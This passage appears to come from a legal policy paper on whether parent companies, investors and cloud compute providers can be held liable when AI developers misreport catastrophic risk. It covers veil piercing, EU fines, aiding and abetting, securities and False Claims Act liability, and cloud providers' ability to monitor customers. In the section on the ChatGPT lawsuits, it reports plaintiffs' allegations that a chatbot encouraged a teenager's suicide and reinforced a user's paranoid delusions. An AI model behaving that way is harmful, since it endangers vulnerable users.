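Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, is the most exposed to liability because it has the power to direct DeepMind's safety work and Google releases the models under its own name. If Google decides to release a model, a plaintiff can sue Google for its own conduct, without having to hold a parent liable for a subsidiary's. SpaceX could face a similar claim if its executives make xAI's safety decisions, but a plaintiff would have to find evidence of what each company's managers decided. When the same person runs both companies, US courts generally presume that person is acting for the subsidiary when giving it orders.

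Plaintiffs have sued OpenAI's parent, the nonprofit foundation. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that the nonprofit was responsible for OpenAI's safety mission and for publishing its Model Specifications, which describe how its models should behave. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which a mother filed after her daughter's death, alleges that the nonprofit was responsible for creating GPT-4o. Both complaints describe the parent's own role, so the plaintiffs may not need to pierce the corporate veil.

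However, suing the foundation after a catastrophe would add little to what victims could recover. Much of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which would lose most of their value when OpenAI ran out of money to pay victims.

Anthropic has no parent company, so a claimant relying on control would have to show that Amazon or Google, alone or together, decided how Anthropic ran its safety work.

### The European rule on fines

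EU competition law makes it much easier to collect from a parent. It imposes fines on an "undertaking", an economic unit that can include several companies. A parent that has decisive influence over a subsidiary's market conduct shares liability for the subsidiary's fine, even if it took no part in the offence and knew nothing about it. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the European Commission can presume this influence if the parent owns all or nearly all of the subsidiary. The parent then has to prove that the subsidiary acted independently, which parents rarely manage.

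The rule also applies to financial investors. In 2014 the Commission fined the cable maker Prysmian for its part in a price-fixing cartel and made Goldman Sachs jointly liable for €37.3 million. A Goldman private equity fund had owned Prysmian during some of the cartel years, but nobody accused Goldman of joining the cartel.

Goldman argued that the presumption should not apply because its fund had sold some of the shares to other investors. The Court of Justice rejected this in January 2021 because the fund had kept all the voting rights, and a shareholder that can cast every vote is in the same position as a sole owner. Once Prysmian had listed on the stock market, Goldman no longer had all the votes, so the Commission had to prove Goldman's influence. It did so with evidence that included Goldman's power to appoint directors.

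This rule would apply well to wholly owned AI developers. The parent would share the fine for a false report unless it could prove that the developer was independent, so a regulator would not need an email in which the parent ordered the false report.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not clearly extend liability to parent companies or investors. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that is hundreds of times the maximum under California's SB 53.

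The article on these fines refers to providers and "their" turnover, and does not mention undertakings or parent companies. For a developer with a turnover of €1 billion in a group with a turnover of €400 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million if only the developer's turnover counts and €12 billion if the whole group's does.

The Commission could argue for the larger figure by analogy with data protection law. In *ILVA* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the maximum fine for a breach of the EU's data protection regulation depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking. But that regulation's preamble gives "undertaking" its competition-law meaning, and the AI Act has no equivalent statement. *ILVA* also concerned only the size of the fine. Making the parent itself pay would go further, and no court appears to have done so under the AI Act.

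The question may matter less for Google. The Act treats a company as a provider if it puts a model on the market under its own name, even if another company developed the model for it. A parent that sells its subsidiary's model under its own brand could therefore owe the fine directly.

### Investors who knowingly help

An investor that does not control the developer can still be liable for aiding and abetting. In California, a plaintiff must prove that the investor knew the developer was breaching a duty and gave the developer substantial assistance or encouragement. Vague suspicion or a careless failure to find out is not enough.

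Elon Musk used this rule against Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, claimed that it had broken a charitable trust by moving its work into a profit-making business, and that Microsoft had helped by investing. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim against Microsoft go to trial, in an order reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*.

The judge relied on what Microsoft's executives had written. In a 2018 email, its chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about OpenAI's commercial plans. Notes from a 2020 meeting recorded a wish not "to get caught up in something". Microsoft replied that OpenAI had promised in their contracts that the deals would not breach any obligation to a third party. The judge said this contradicted Musk's evidence but did not cancel it out. Similarly, a developer's written promise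 that its risk reports were accurate might not protect an investor whose own emails showed that it did not believe the reports.

Microsoft won in May 2026 on grounds unrelated to what it knew. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, so it never considered whether Microsoft had aided a breach. The verdict was advisory, but the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft's trial lawyer told The American Lawyer (2026) that the company's defence was that it had been a responsible partner and knew of no conditions on Musk's donations.

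The January order also left open whether investing money counts as substantial assistance, because Microsoft had challenged only the claim that it knew of a breach. Suppose an investor sees the 1% estimate in a developer's files, knows that the public report says 0.1%, and invests $5 billion anyway. A victim could prove what the investor knew, but might struggle to show that the investment assisted the misreporting, since the money would pay for chips and salaries and the developer could have published the same false report without it. The claim would be stronger if the investor had asked for a more reassuring figure before a funding round, or had pressed the developer to release the model despite the evidence.

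The victims would also need to identify a wrong that the investor had helped the developer commit. They could not rely on SB 53's ban on false statements, because only the Attorney General can enforce it. They would probably have to show that the developer had defrauded them or had carelessly released a dangerous model. Fraud would be hard to prove, since most people hurt in a disaster would never have read the developer's risk report.

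### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Two lawsuits against OpenAI accuse investors of helping to cause a death. Both concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and allege that people with influence over OpenAI knew it had cut its safety testing short. Neither is about a risk report filed with a government, but the same allegation would likely be the main one in a case about misreported risk.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, took his own life. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods. They sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and ten unnamed investors, listed as "John Doe Investors 1-10". Their law firm, Edelson PC, alleged that these investors pushed OpenAI to release GPT-4o sooner, knowing this would shorten safety tests, and overruled people who wanted to delay. The complaint does not identify the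 investors or describe any message from them, and they were still unnamed in the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*. California lets plaintiffs sue unknown people and add their names later, so the allegation may depend on what OpenAI's internal documents show.

The seven claims in the original complaint include defective design, failure to warn and negligence, but not aiding and abetting. The Raines would therefore have to show that the investors were themselves responsible for how OpenAI designed or released the product. If the investors only asked for a faster launch, a court may well find that OpenAI alone made the decision.

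The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, filed the other lawsuit in December 2025 through its executor, First County Bank. Police said that her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his delusions that she was conspiring against him. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that this was the first wrongful death case over a chatbot to target Microsoft. The estate alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". It also sued 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors.

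The allegation that Microsoft approved the release is more specific than the one against the Raines' unnamed investors. If the estate can prove that Microsoft had a say in the decision and knew about the shortened tests, it could argue both that Microsoft was itself negligent and that Microsoft knowingly helped OpenAI. If Microsoft only learned of OpenAI's plans and did not object, its defense would be much stronger, since the law does not usually require an investor to stop a company from harming others.

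The estate also says OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* quotes a further allegation that Altman overrode the safety team's objections. When the estate sued, OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but it did not address the merits.

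No court has decided in either case whether a backer can be liable. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (February 3, 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined both cases with ten other lawsuits against OpenAI, over the objections of the Raines and First County Bank. He paused all twelve until a judge was in place to manage them, and barred the parties from disputing in the meantime whether the complaints were legally sound.

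By July 2026 the litigation had grown to about two dozen lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number could reach 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman, who now manages the cases, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August. There appears to have been no ruling yet on whether Microsoft or the unnamed investors are liable. A separate federal lawsuit by Soelberg's estate is also continuing. Courthouse News reported that the federal judge refused to pause it while the state court dealt with the Adams case.

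### Control over what shareholders are told

US securities law lets shareholders sue a company that misleads them. Under section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, anyone who controls a company that has broken the law is jointly and severally liable with it, unless they show that they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Control means the power to direct the company's management and policies.

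The shareholders must first prove that the developer committed securities fraud. This means showing that it knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Federal courts disagree about what else the shareholders must prove against the controller. Some, including those in New York, require evidence that the controller culpably took part in the fraud. Those in California do not, and leave it to the controller to prove its good faith.

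The law on opinions fits risk estimates well. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements in the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the Supreme Court said that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. A developer that told investors it considered the risk low, without mentioning that its own tests suggested otherwise, could therefore be liable even if its executives believed what they said.

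Among the independent developers' backers, the OpenAI Foundation looks most like a controller, because it can appoint and remove OpenAI's directors. If OpenAI misled people who bought its shares and they lost $30 billion, the foundation could owe the whole sum, even though it owns far less than half of the company. Microsoft and SoftBank could more easily argue that they have influence but not control. Shareholders could not instead sue an investor for aiding and abetting the fraud, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that private plaintiffs have no such claim under the main securities fraud provision, although the Securities and Exchange Commission can bring one.

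The main weakness of this route for the public is that it compensates shareholders who overpaid, while a town that loses its water supply in an AI-assisted cyberattack gets nothing. It still gives a controlling backer a reason to care whether the developer's statements about risk are accurate, and shareholders can sue as soon as the truth comes out, without waiting for a disaster.

### Investors in companies that cheat the government

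The federal False Claims Act makes a person who cheats the government pay three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. It also covers those who cause another company to submit false claims, and prosecutors and whistleblowers have used this provision against private equity firms that own healthcare companies.

The mental health provider South Bay billed Massachusetts's public health insurance programme for therapy by unlicensed or unsupervised staff. In 2021 a federal judge ruled that a jury could find that South Bay's owner, the private equity firm H.I.G. Capital, had caused the false claims. H.I.G.'s people held most of the board seats and were involved in running the business, and the firm had the power to fix the problem but did not. H.I.G. settled for about $20 million. Also in 2021, Ancor Holdings paid about $1.8 million over allegations that it had learned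 of illegal payments while checking a medical testing company before investing, and had let them continue.

These cases show that an investor can be liable for tolerating a fraud it had the power to stop, but a minority investor in an AI developer would usually lack that power.

In Massachusetts, investors can now be liable under the state's False Claims Act if they know of a violation and fail to disclose it. Governor Maura Healey signed the amendment in January 2025, and it took effect on April 8. Arnold & Porter's *Investors Beware* (2025) notes that the act had not previously covered investors who merely knew of a violation. Sidley's *Massachusetts Law Imposes FCA Liability on Healthcare Investors For Failures to Disclose* (2025) says that it now covers more conduct by investors than the federal False Claims Act does. The amendment was part of a healthcare law, but its wording is not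 limited to healthcare.

The new clause appears in Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5B*. It makes an investor liable if three things are true:

- It has an ownership or investment interest in a person or company that has violated the act.
- It knows about the violation.
- It does not tell the state, or the city or other public body concerned, within 60 days of identifying the violation.

An investor that stays silent about a fraud can be liable even if it did not cause the fraud, help with it or profit from it. It faces the same penalties as the company that lied, which are $5,500 to $11,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, plus three times the government's losses and the cost of the lawsuit.

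A separate section, Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5A*, defines an ownership or investment interest to include any stake above 10%. It also includes a stake of any size held by an investor who raises capital and invests it in particular assets, or by a pooled fund that seeks a return. A venture capital fund with 2% of a developer could therefore be covered, while a technology company that held 9% directly might not be. The rule does not cover a cloud firm with no stake in the developer.

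An investor "knows" about a violation if it has actual knowledge, deliberately avoids the truth or recklessly disregards it. An investor that saw clear warning signs and refused to look would therefore count as knowing, which removes some of the advantage of not asking questions. But the 60 days run from "identifying" the violation, and the act does not specify when an investor has identified a violation it deliberately avoided discovering. A court could count the 60 days from when the warning signs appeared, or decide that the period never began.

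The act protects only public money, which is its largest gap for misreported AI risk. A developer that filed a false risk report with a regulator would not break the act, because the report is not a request for payment. An investor that knew the report was false and said nothing would not break it either. The act could apply if a developer sold its model to the state and lied about the model's risks to win or keep the contract.

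Suppose a state agency pays $10 million for a system that is worthless to it and that it would have rejected had it known the true risk. The developer could owe $30 million plus penalties. An investor that knew and kept quiet could owe as much, because the act does not scale the sum to the investor's stake. The investor might argue that it owes less, because the act triples the losses that the state suffers "because of such violation". If the state had already paid in full before the investor learned of the fraud, the investor's silence may have cost the state very little.

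Even $30 million would be too small to change the behaviour of a large AI investor. In the earlier example, an investor with 10% of a developer would lose $3 billion if the truth about a false report came out, so it would still be better off keeping quiet unless the state's losses ran into the billions. The state's losses might be that large after a disaster, because the act also counts consequential losses, such as damage to the state's own computer systems, though not harm to private victims.

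The act treats investors that come forward more generously than companies that commit the fraud. An investor that reports a violation within 60 days of identifying it owes nothing under the new clause. For a company that commits the fraud, a court can cut damages from three times the loss to two if the company reports within 30 days, before it knows of any investigation, and cooperates fully. The act does not require investors to monitor companies, unlike the scheme that Arlen and Kraakman favour. An investor that makes no checks, and sees no warning signs that it could be accused of ignoring, owes nothing even if the company's statements are false.

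## Can a compute provider be made to pay under present law?

A court cannot pierce the corporate veil to reach a cloud firm that owns no part of a developer, and the Massachusetts law on silent investors does not cover such a firm. Disaster victims would have to argue that the firm supplied part of a defective product, or that it knowingly helped the developer do wrong. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida let both arguments proceed against Google. The case concerned a chatbot and a teenager's death, not a risk report, but it appears to be the fullest ruling so far on whether a company that supplies an AI firm's chips can be liable for harm its customer causes.

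### Google's part in Character.AI

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with AI characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with the app's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She later told the court that she wanted to drop Alphabet, so the ruling does not address the parent company.

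Because the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before anyone had produced evidence, she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. According to those allegations, Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model. In 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google staff feared that users would read too much into the model's words. The two engineers left that November and founded Character Technologies.

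In May 2023 Google's cloud business began supplying the startup with AI chips in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that the lender can turn into shares. In August 2024 the startup announced that Google would pay $2.7 billion to license its model. Google rehired both founders and gave up the note.

Google replied that it had not made or distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services was not aiding and abetting. It also denied that the app contained any of its proprietary technology.

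### Is computing power a component?

Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable for harm done by the finished product if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable when the component was not defective, if it played a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, and this integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

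The component in Garcia's complaint was Google's language model, not its chips. Conway said the claim would have failed if Character Technologies had only used technology like LaMDA's that Google had made public. It survived because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology. The chips mattered as evidence of how closely Google was involved. Garcia alleged that without them the app "wouldn't be a product", and Conway accepted that so much involvement could show that Google had helped build its models into the app. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which designing car seats jointly with the carmaker Saturn was not enough to make a company liable.

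A firm that only rents out chips would have a stronger defence, because it supplies no model and chips that run a dangerous model correctly are not defective. It could also argue that the chips used in training are not part of the model, just as an oven is not part of the bread baked in it. Conway did not have to decide whether computing power alone can be a component.

The theory also works only if the AI system is a product. Conway treated the app as a product for complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas it expressed. If a model gave someone expert help with a biological weapon, the developer would argue that the harm came from information, while the victims would argue that it came from badly designed safeguards.

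Garcia's negligence claim survived too, but Conway discussed the defendants as a group. She found that they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and that they could control that risk. That reasoning does not show what duty a company would owe if it had supplied only the computing power.

The law professor Eric Goldman criticised the component ruling in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Goldman, who said he was not an expert in product liability, thought the ruling might make any company that lets others build on its language model strictly liable for whatever they build. Model makers would then stop letting other developers use their models and offer only their own products, leaving an already concentrated industry with even fewer competitors.

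This objection applies most directly to companies that supply models. A cloud firm needs outside customers, but it might turn away small developers, just as a bank facing liability might refuse to lend to a garage.

### What counts as knowing help

Florida's test for aiding and abetting resembles California's. Garcia had to allege that Character Technologies committed a wrong, that Google knew about it and that Google gave substantial assistance. Recklessly ignoring warning signs does not count as knowledge, but a victim can prove actual knowledge indirectly. Conway cited a case in which a bank's fraud investigator looked into a customer's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was going on. An appeals court held that such facts could show that the bank knew of the customer's Ponzi scheme.

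Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA, the model she said Character.AI was built on. Conway found that the research went beyond warning signs and could show that Google knew the startup was distributing a defective product. Goldman pointed out that Google or the startup might have fixed the problems after 2021, so Google might have believed the app was safe.

If the allegations were true, Google knew about the danger from building an earlier model itself, not from supplying chips or watching how the startup used them. An ordinary cloud firm would have no such history with its customer's model.

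Google's main obstacle on assistance was that its case differed from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of a lawsuit accusing social media companies of aiding an attack by the terrorist group ISIS. ISIS had used their platforms to recruit and raise money, but on the same terms as everyone else. Conway thought Google's cloud service was different because it was available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had tailored it to the startup's specific needs. Garcia also alleged that Google gave the startup a lot of help over a long time and had close ties to it.

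Frontier developers' cloud contracts are more like Google's arrangement than Twitter's. They are worth billions of dollars, and providers often plan whole data centres around one customer. If the rest of Conway's reasoning holds, Amazon or Microsoft would find it hard to describe such a contract as a routine service, and would have to argue that they did not know of any wrongdoing.

### The settlement

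A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle the case before trial, on terms that were not immediately available (Reuters, *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide*, 2026). The agreement also covered the two founders, and the defendants settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The judge dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

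No court therefore decided whether Google was liable, or whether the allegations about its knowledge were true. One trial judge ruled only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to continue, and other judges do not have to follow that ruling. Garcia's lawyers see broader significance in the case, and Tech Justice Law's page on *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* describes the aiding claim as a path towards suing large technology companies that supply money and infrastructure for their partners' harmful products.

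### The Supreme Court narrows the idea of aiding

That path has become harder since Conway's ruling. Two weeks later, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to hold American gunmakers liable for guns that reached drug cartels. In the Court's opinion, Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the gunmakers knew some dealers were selling illegally (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). But Mexico had not named the dealers or identified particular illegal sales. The gunmakers sold to independent distributors, not to the dealers, and according to Mexico's own complaint, the gunmakers treated honest and dishonest dealers alike.

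Kagan wrote that aiding usually means helping with a specific wrong, and that failing to prevent one is rarely enough. An "ordinary merchant" does not become liable for every misuse of its goods, even if it knows that some customers will misuse them. To be liable, it has to take steps to promote the misuse.

Kagan's example of a supplier that did so was Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy convicted in the 1940s of helping a small-town doctor sell narcotics illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which was at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that doctors were using it to supply illegal sales.

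Few compute providers would resemble that pharmacy. A huge order of morphine was itself a sign of crime, but any frontier developer, honest or not, normally orders chips in huge quantities. The comparison would be much closer if California's Attorney General told a cloud firm that a developer had lied about a particular model, and the firm then offered a discount to speed up that model's release.

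In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 2026), the US Supreme Court went further, though only for copyright. Over about two years, music companies had sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices that customers' connections were being used to copy music illegally. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for illegal copying, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable. It ruled that a service provider is liable for customers' copying only if it intended that copying, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the provider encouraged it or sold a service tailored to it. A service with substantial lawful uses is not tailored to copying, and knowing that some customers will copy is not enough to show intent.

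Conway asked whether Google had tailored its service to the customer, while the justices asked whether Cox had tailored its service to the wrongdoing. A cloud firm that builds a cluster of 100,000 chips for one developer has tailored it to that customer, but the developer can use it to train a safe model as easily as a dangerous one. If courts applied the *Cox* test to other kinds of harm, tailoring to the customer, which counted most heavily against Google's cloud service, would no longer matter.

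State courts do not have to apply the Supreme Court's standard for aiding, because they decide what aiding means under their own injury law. *Cox* interprets copyright law, and the Mexico case depended on a federal statute that protects gunmakers. But judges often borrow from the Supreme Court's decisions, as Judge Conway did when she used *Taamneh* to interpret a claim under Florida law.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought ordinary aiding-and-abetting law could apply to copyright. Under that law, a court can infer that a supplier intended a wrong if the supplier knew the wrong was substantially certain to follow. For example, someone who hands over a gun knowing the recipient will shoot a person with it can be liable without wanting anyone to be shot. Cox lacked that knowledge because the notices it received identified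 an internet connection, which a whole household or university might share, not the person who had copied the music.

A compute provider knows who its large customers are, so it could not use Cox's excuse. But an AI catastrophe is seldom substantially certain. In the running example, the chance is 1% a year even according to the developer's own files. Victims would have a stronger case if they argued that the provider helped the developer release a model the developer had tested carelessly. A provider that had seen the evidence could be certain that the testing was careless, however unlikely the disaster was. Its chips would also be a greater help with the release than with a false report, because the developer could not offer the model to the public without them, and they do nothing to help it write the report.

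### The new European rule on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including cloud software, as a product, so an AI developer can owe compensation for a defective model even if it was not careless. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data, but businesses cannot claim for their own losses.

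The directive does not cover services as such, but it does cover a "related service", meaning a digital service so closely connected to a product that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Such a service counts as a component if the product's manufacturer connects it to the product or controls the connection. The cloud capacity used to run a model could be a related service, since the model cannot answer users without it. The capacity used to train the model fits the definition less well, because the finished model no longer depends on it.

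Even so, a component maker is liable only if its component was defective and made the whole product defective. A cloud firm could be liable if a security flaw in its servers let an attacker tamper with a model. If the servers worked properly and the model was dangerous, the defect would be the developer's. The directive therefore gives victims little help against a firm that only supplied computing power to a developer that understated its model's risks.

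A cloud firm that also sells models is more exposed to liability. If it puts its own name on another company's model, the directive treats it as the manufacturer. If it only distributes the model, it can be liable when the victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the firm does not name one, or its own EU supplier, within a month. The leading American developers already have European subsidiaries, so victims would seldom need that rule.

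### What a provider can see

In the United States, then, a provider's liability depends heavily on what it knows. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what providers can observe and proposed that they act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks check their customers' identities and watch for money laundering. Providers would secure their data centres, keep records, verify what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. The proposal was meant to help regulators, and did not depend on making providers pay for harm their customers caused.

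The table summarises what providers can observe, according to Heim and colleagues, and adds what each kind of information might reveal about a risk report.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and payment details | Yes, but a customer can falsify some of it | Who was training a model |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it | A large training run that the developer had not disclosed |
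| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the developer was training a model or running a finished one |
| Activity of individual chips | Some providers collect it | The same, in more detail |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Which safety tests the developer ran and what they found |

The usage records are good evidence of scale. If a developer rents 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and runs them at 40% of capacity, together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate they would pass the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 after about 29 days. A provider could therefore find out that a developer claiming to be below the threshold had enough capacity to exceed it. The provider would still have to show that the developer had used all of that computation on one model.

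Software can help a compute provider work out what its customers are doing. In one set of tests, it identified which of ten types of AI model a computer was working on with 95% accuracy, without seeing the code. But Heim and colleagues warn that most such tests used standardised tasks and few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A developer could also disguise its work, or split it among several cloud providers so that none saw all of it.

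Timing can also reveal a discrepancy. If a developer reported three months of safety testing on a finished model, but millions of people began using the model ten days after its training ended, the provider would have reason to ask questions. The developer might have a good answer, such as having done the testing on another company's machines.

Heavy use of a model before its release could similarly suggest that the developer was relying on it internally. But the provider could not check what the developer had told California about that use, because the summaries it gave the state are not public.

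Safety tests are mostly invisible to compute providers. Heim and colleagues found that a provider cannot verify whether a developer ran a particular evaluation without access to the developer's code and data.

### Encryption, contracts and the Constitution

Providers have deliberately made that access difficult. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt stored data, and how Amazon and Microsoft customers can keep the keys themselves. All three also sell confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, so that the provider's own staff cannot read it. Amazon promises not to look at customers' content without their consent unless the law requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default, while Google's terms are less explicit.

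The same technology might eventually make checking easier. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could let a developer prove that it had run a certain test without revealing its code. This would not prove that the developer had interpreted the result honestly.

Lu argues that a law ordering providers to look inside their customers' work might violate the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches and does not normally apply to private companies, but a court may treat a company as the government's agent if a law forces it to search its customers' data. Customers who encrypted their data would then have a good argument that they reasonably expected it to stay private, although courts have not settled the point. Ordinary usage records have much less protection. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that people cannot expect the numbers they dial to stay private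 from the government, because the phone company records them for its own business.

Lu sees a similar divide under the First Amendment, which limits when the government can make companies speak. A state could probably require a provider to report that a customer had used a certain number of chips for a month, because that is a plain fact. It is less clear that a state could require the provider to judge whether the customer's model could be used maliciously, because that is partly a matter of opinion. A duty to certify that a developer's 0.1% risk estimate was sound would face the same objection. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software to break its own encryption would probably be compelled speech.

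A customer can still agree by contract to hand over its test results. It is less clear what would happen if a law did not order providers to check but made them heavily liable when they failed to. In a case about child abuse images, a federal appeals court distinguished a duty to report what a company already knew from a law that would "compel or encourage" it to search. A customer could argue that heavy liability encourages providers to search.

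### When the provider is also an investor

A firm that only supplied the chips would rarely have the actual knowledge needed for an aiding claim. It might discover an undisclosed training run or an implausible testing schedule, but it could not tell from its own records that the developer had understated the risk. In the running example, the developer's usage records would look the same whether the chance of a catastrophe was 0.1% or 1%.

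A compute provider that also invests in a developer can learn more about it through due diligence. If it finds the 1% figure in the files, it knows something it could not have learned from running the servers. Supplying chips may also be easier to describe as substantial assistance than supplying money, a question that the judge in Musk's case against Microsoft left open. The investment could provide the knowledge, and the cloud contract could provide the assistance. This leaves Amazon, Google and Microsoft more exposed than a company that only invests or only supplies compute.

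A compute provider's investment and cloud teams might not share what they know. US courts usually treat what employees learn in their work as known to their company, but many will not find guilty knowledge by combining facts that different employees each knew innocently. A firm could therefore protect itself by keeping the two teams from sharing information.

If the firm learned that a report was false, it would have to decide whether to keep supplying the developer. Amazon's standard policy forbids customers to use its cloud for illegal or fraudulent activity, and lets the company investigate suspected violations. But cutting off the developer would damage the firm's investment and its cloud revenue. After *Cox*, its lawyers could also argue that a firm is not liable merely for continuing to provide an ordinary service to a customer it knows is engaged in wrongdoing. That argument would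 be weaker if the firm had seen the evidence, helped to plan the release and built the data centre the model needed.

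## Would money and computing power move away from oversight?

A backer that dislikes a liability rule can leave the market by selling its shares or refusing to supply chips. It can also keep doing business with the developer but stop overseeing it, by restructuring the deal so that victims cannot collect from the backer or so that the backer no longer learns about the risks. Leaving the market reduces the developer's money and computing power, whereas ending only the oversight lets the dangerous work continue when nobody with money has a reason to check it. US banks seem to have done some of both after *Fleet Factors*.

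### What liability would cost an investor

Suppose an investor owns 15% of a developer, a stake worth $10 billion. Each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves $20 billion in damages the developer cannot pay. Under pro rata liability, the investor would owe its 15% share, or $3 billion, so its expected cost is $30 million a year, or 0.3% of the stake. Under joint and several liability, victims could collect the whole $20 billion from this investor, so its expected cost is $200 million a year, or 2% of the stake.

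An investor hoping for a return of 20% a year would hardly notice a cost of 0.3%. A cost of 2% would take a tenth of that return, and this is an average that includes a one-in-100 chance of a bill twice the size of the stake. If the unpaid damages were $80 billion, as in the running example, the costs would rise to 1.2% and 8%, and 8% would drive many investors away.

The choice of rule matters even more to small shareholders.

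| Investor's stake | Expected yearly cost, pro rata | Expected yearly cost, whole sum |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, worth $10 billion | $30 million (0.3% of the stake) | $200 million (2%) |
| 0.1%, worth $67 million | $200,000 (0.3%) | $200 million (300%) |

Few investors with a $67 million stake have $20 billion, so most could pay only what their other assets are worth. Under joint and several liability, the shares would therefore appeal most to investors who own little else.

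### Moving the risk into a company without money

A court can normally seize only property that the debtor owns. In *The Death of Liability* (1996), LoPucki argued that this lets companies avoid paying for accidents. A company can sell its factories to a separate firm, pay the proceeds to its shareholders and rent the factories back. It then operates as before but owns nothing that victims can seize. Banks can demand guarantees from the owners, but accident victims have no chance to bargain. LoPucki expected computerised record-keeping to make these arrangements cheap and competition to spread them.

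Schwarcz replied three years later, in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, that judgment-proofing deals would remain rare. Selling a factory leaves victims no worse off, because the company receives cash of equal value. They lose only when the company pays that cash to its shareholders. To get that far, the company might have to pay 35% tax on its gain from the sale and would damage its reputation, and those responsible could face personal or even criminal liability. An unrelated buyer that knowingly helped would want payment for the risk. Deals within a corporate group are easier because only the parent has to benefit, but Schwarcz thought existing law already made them unattractive.

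Schwarcz also relied on figures that James White collected from public companies. The median company's assets were about 1.75 times its liabilities, with no long-term trend, and companies carried about as much liability insurance in 1995 as in 1981. But White's data combined each parent with its subsidiaries, so they could not show whether a rich group had a subsidiary with no money. White looked separately at 22 companies in risky businesses and found no significant trend towards more subsidiaries, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

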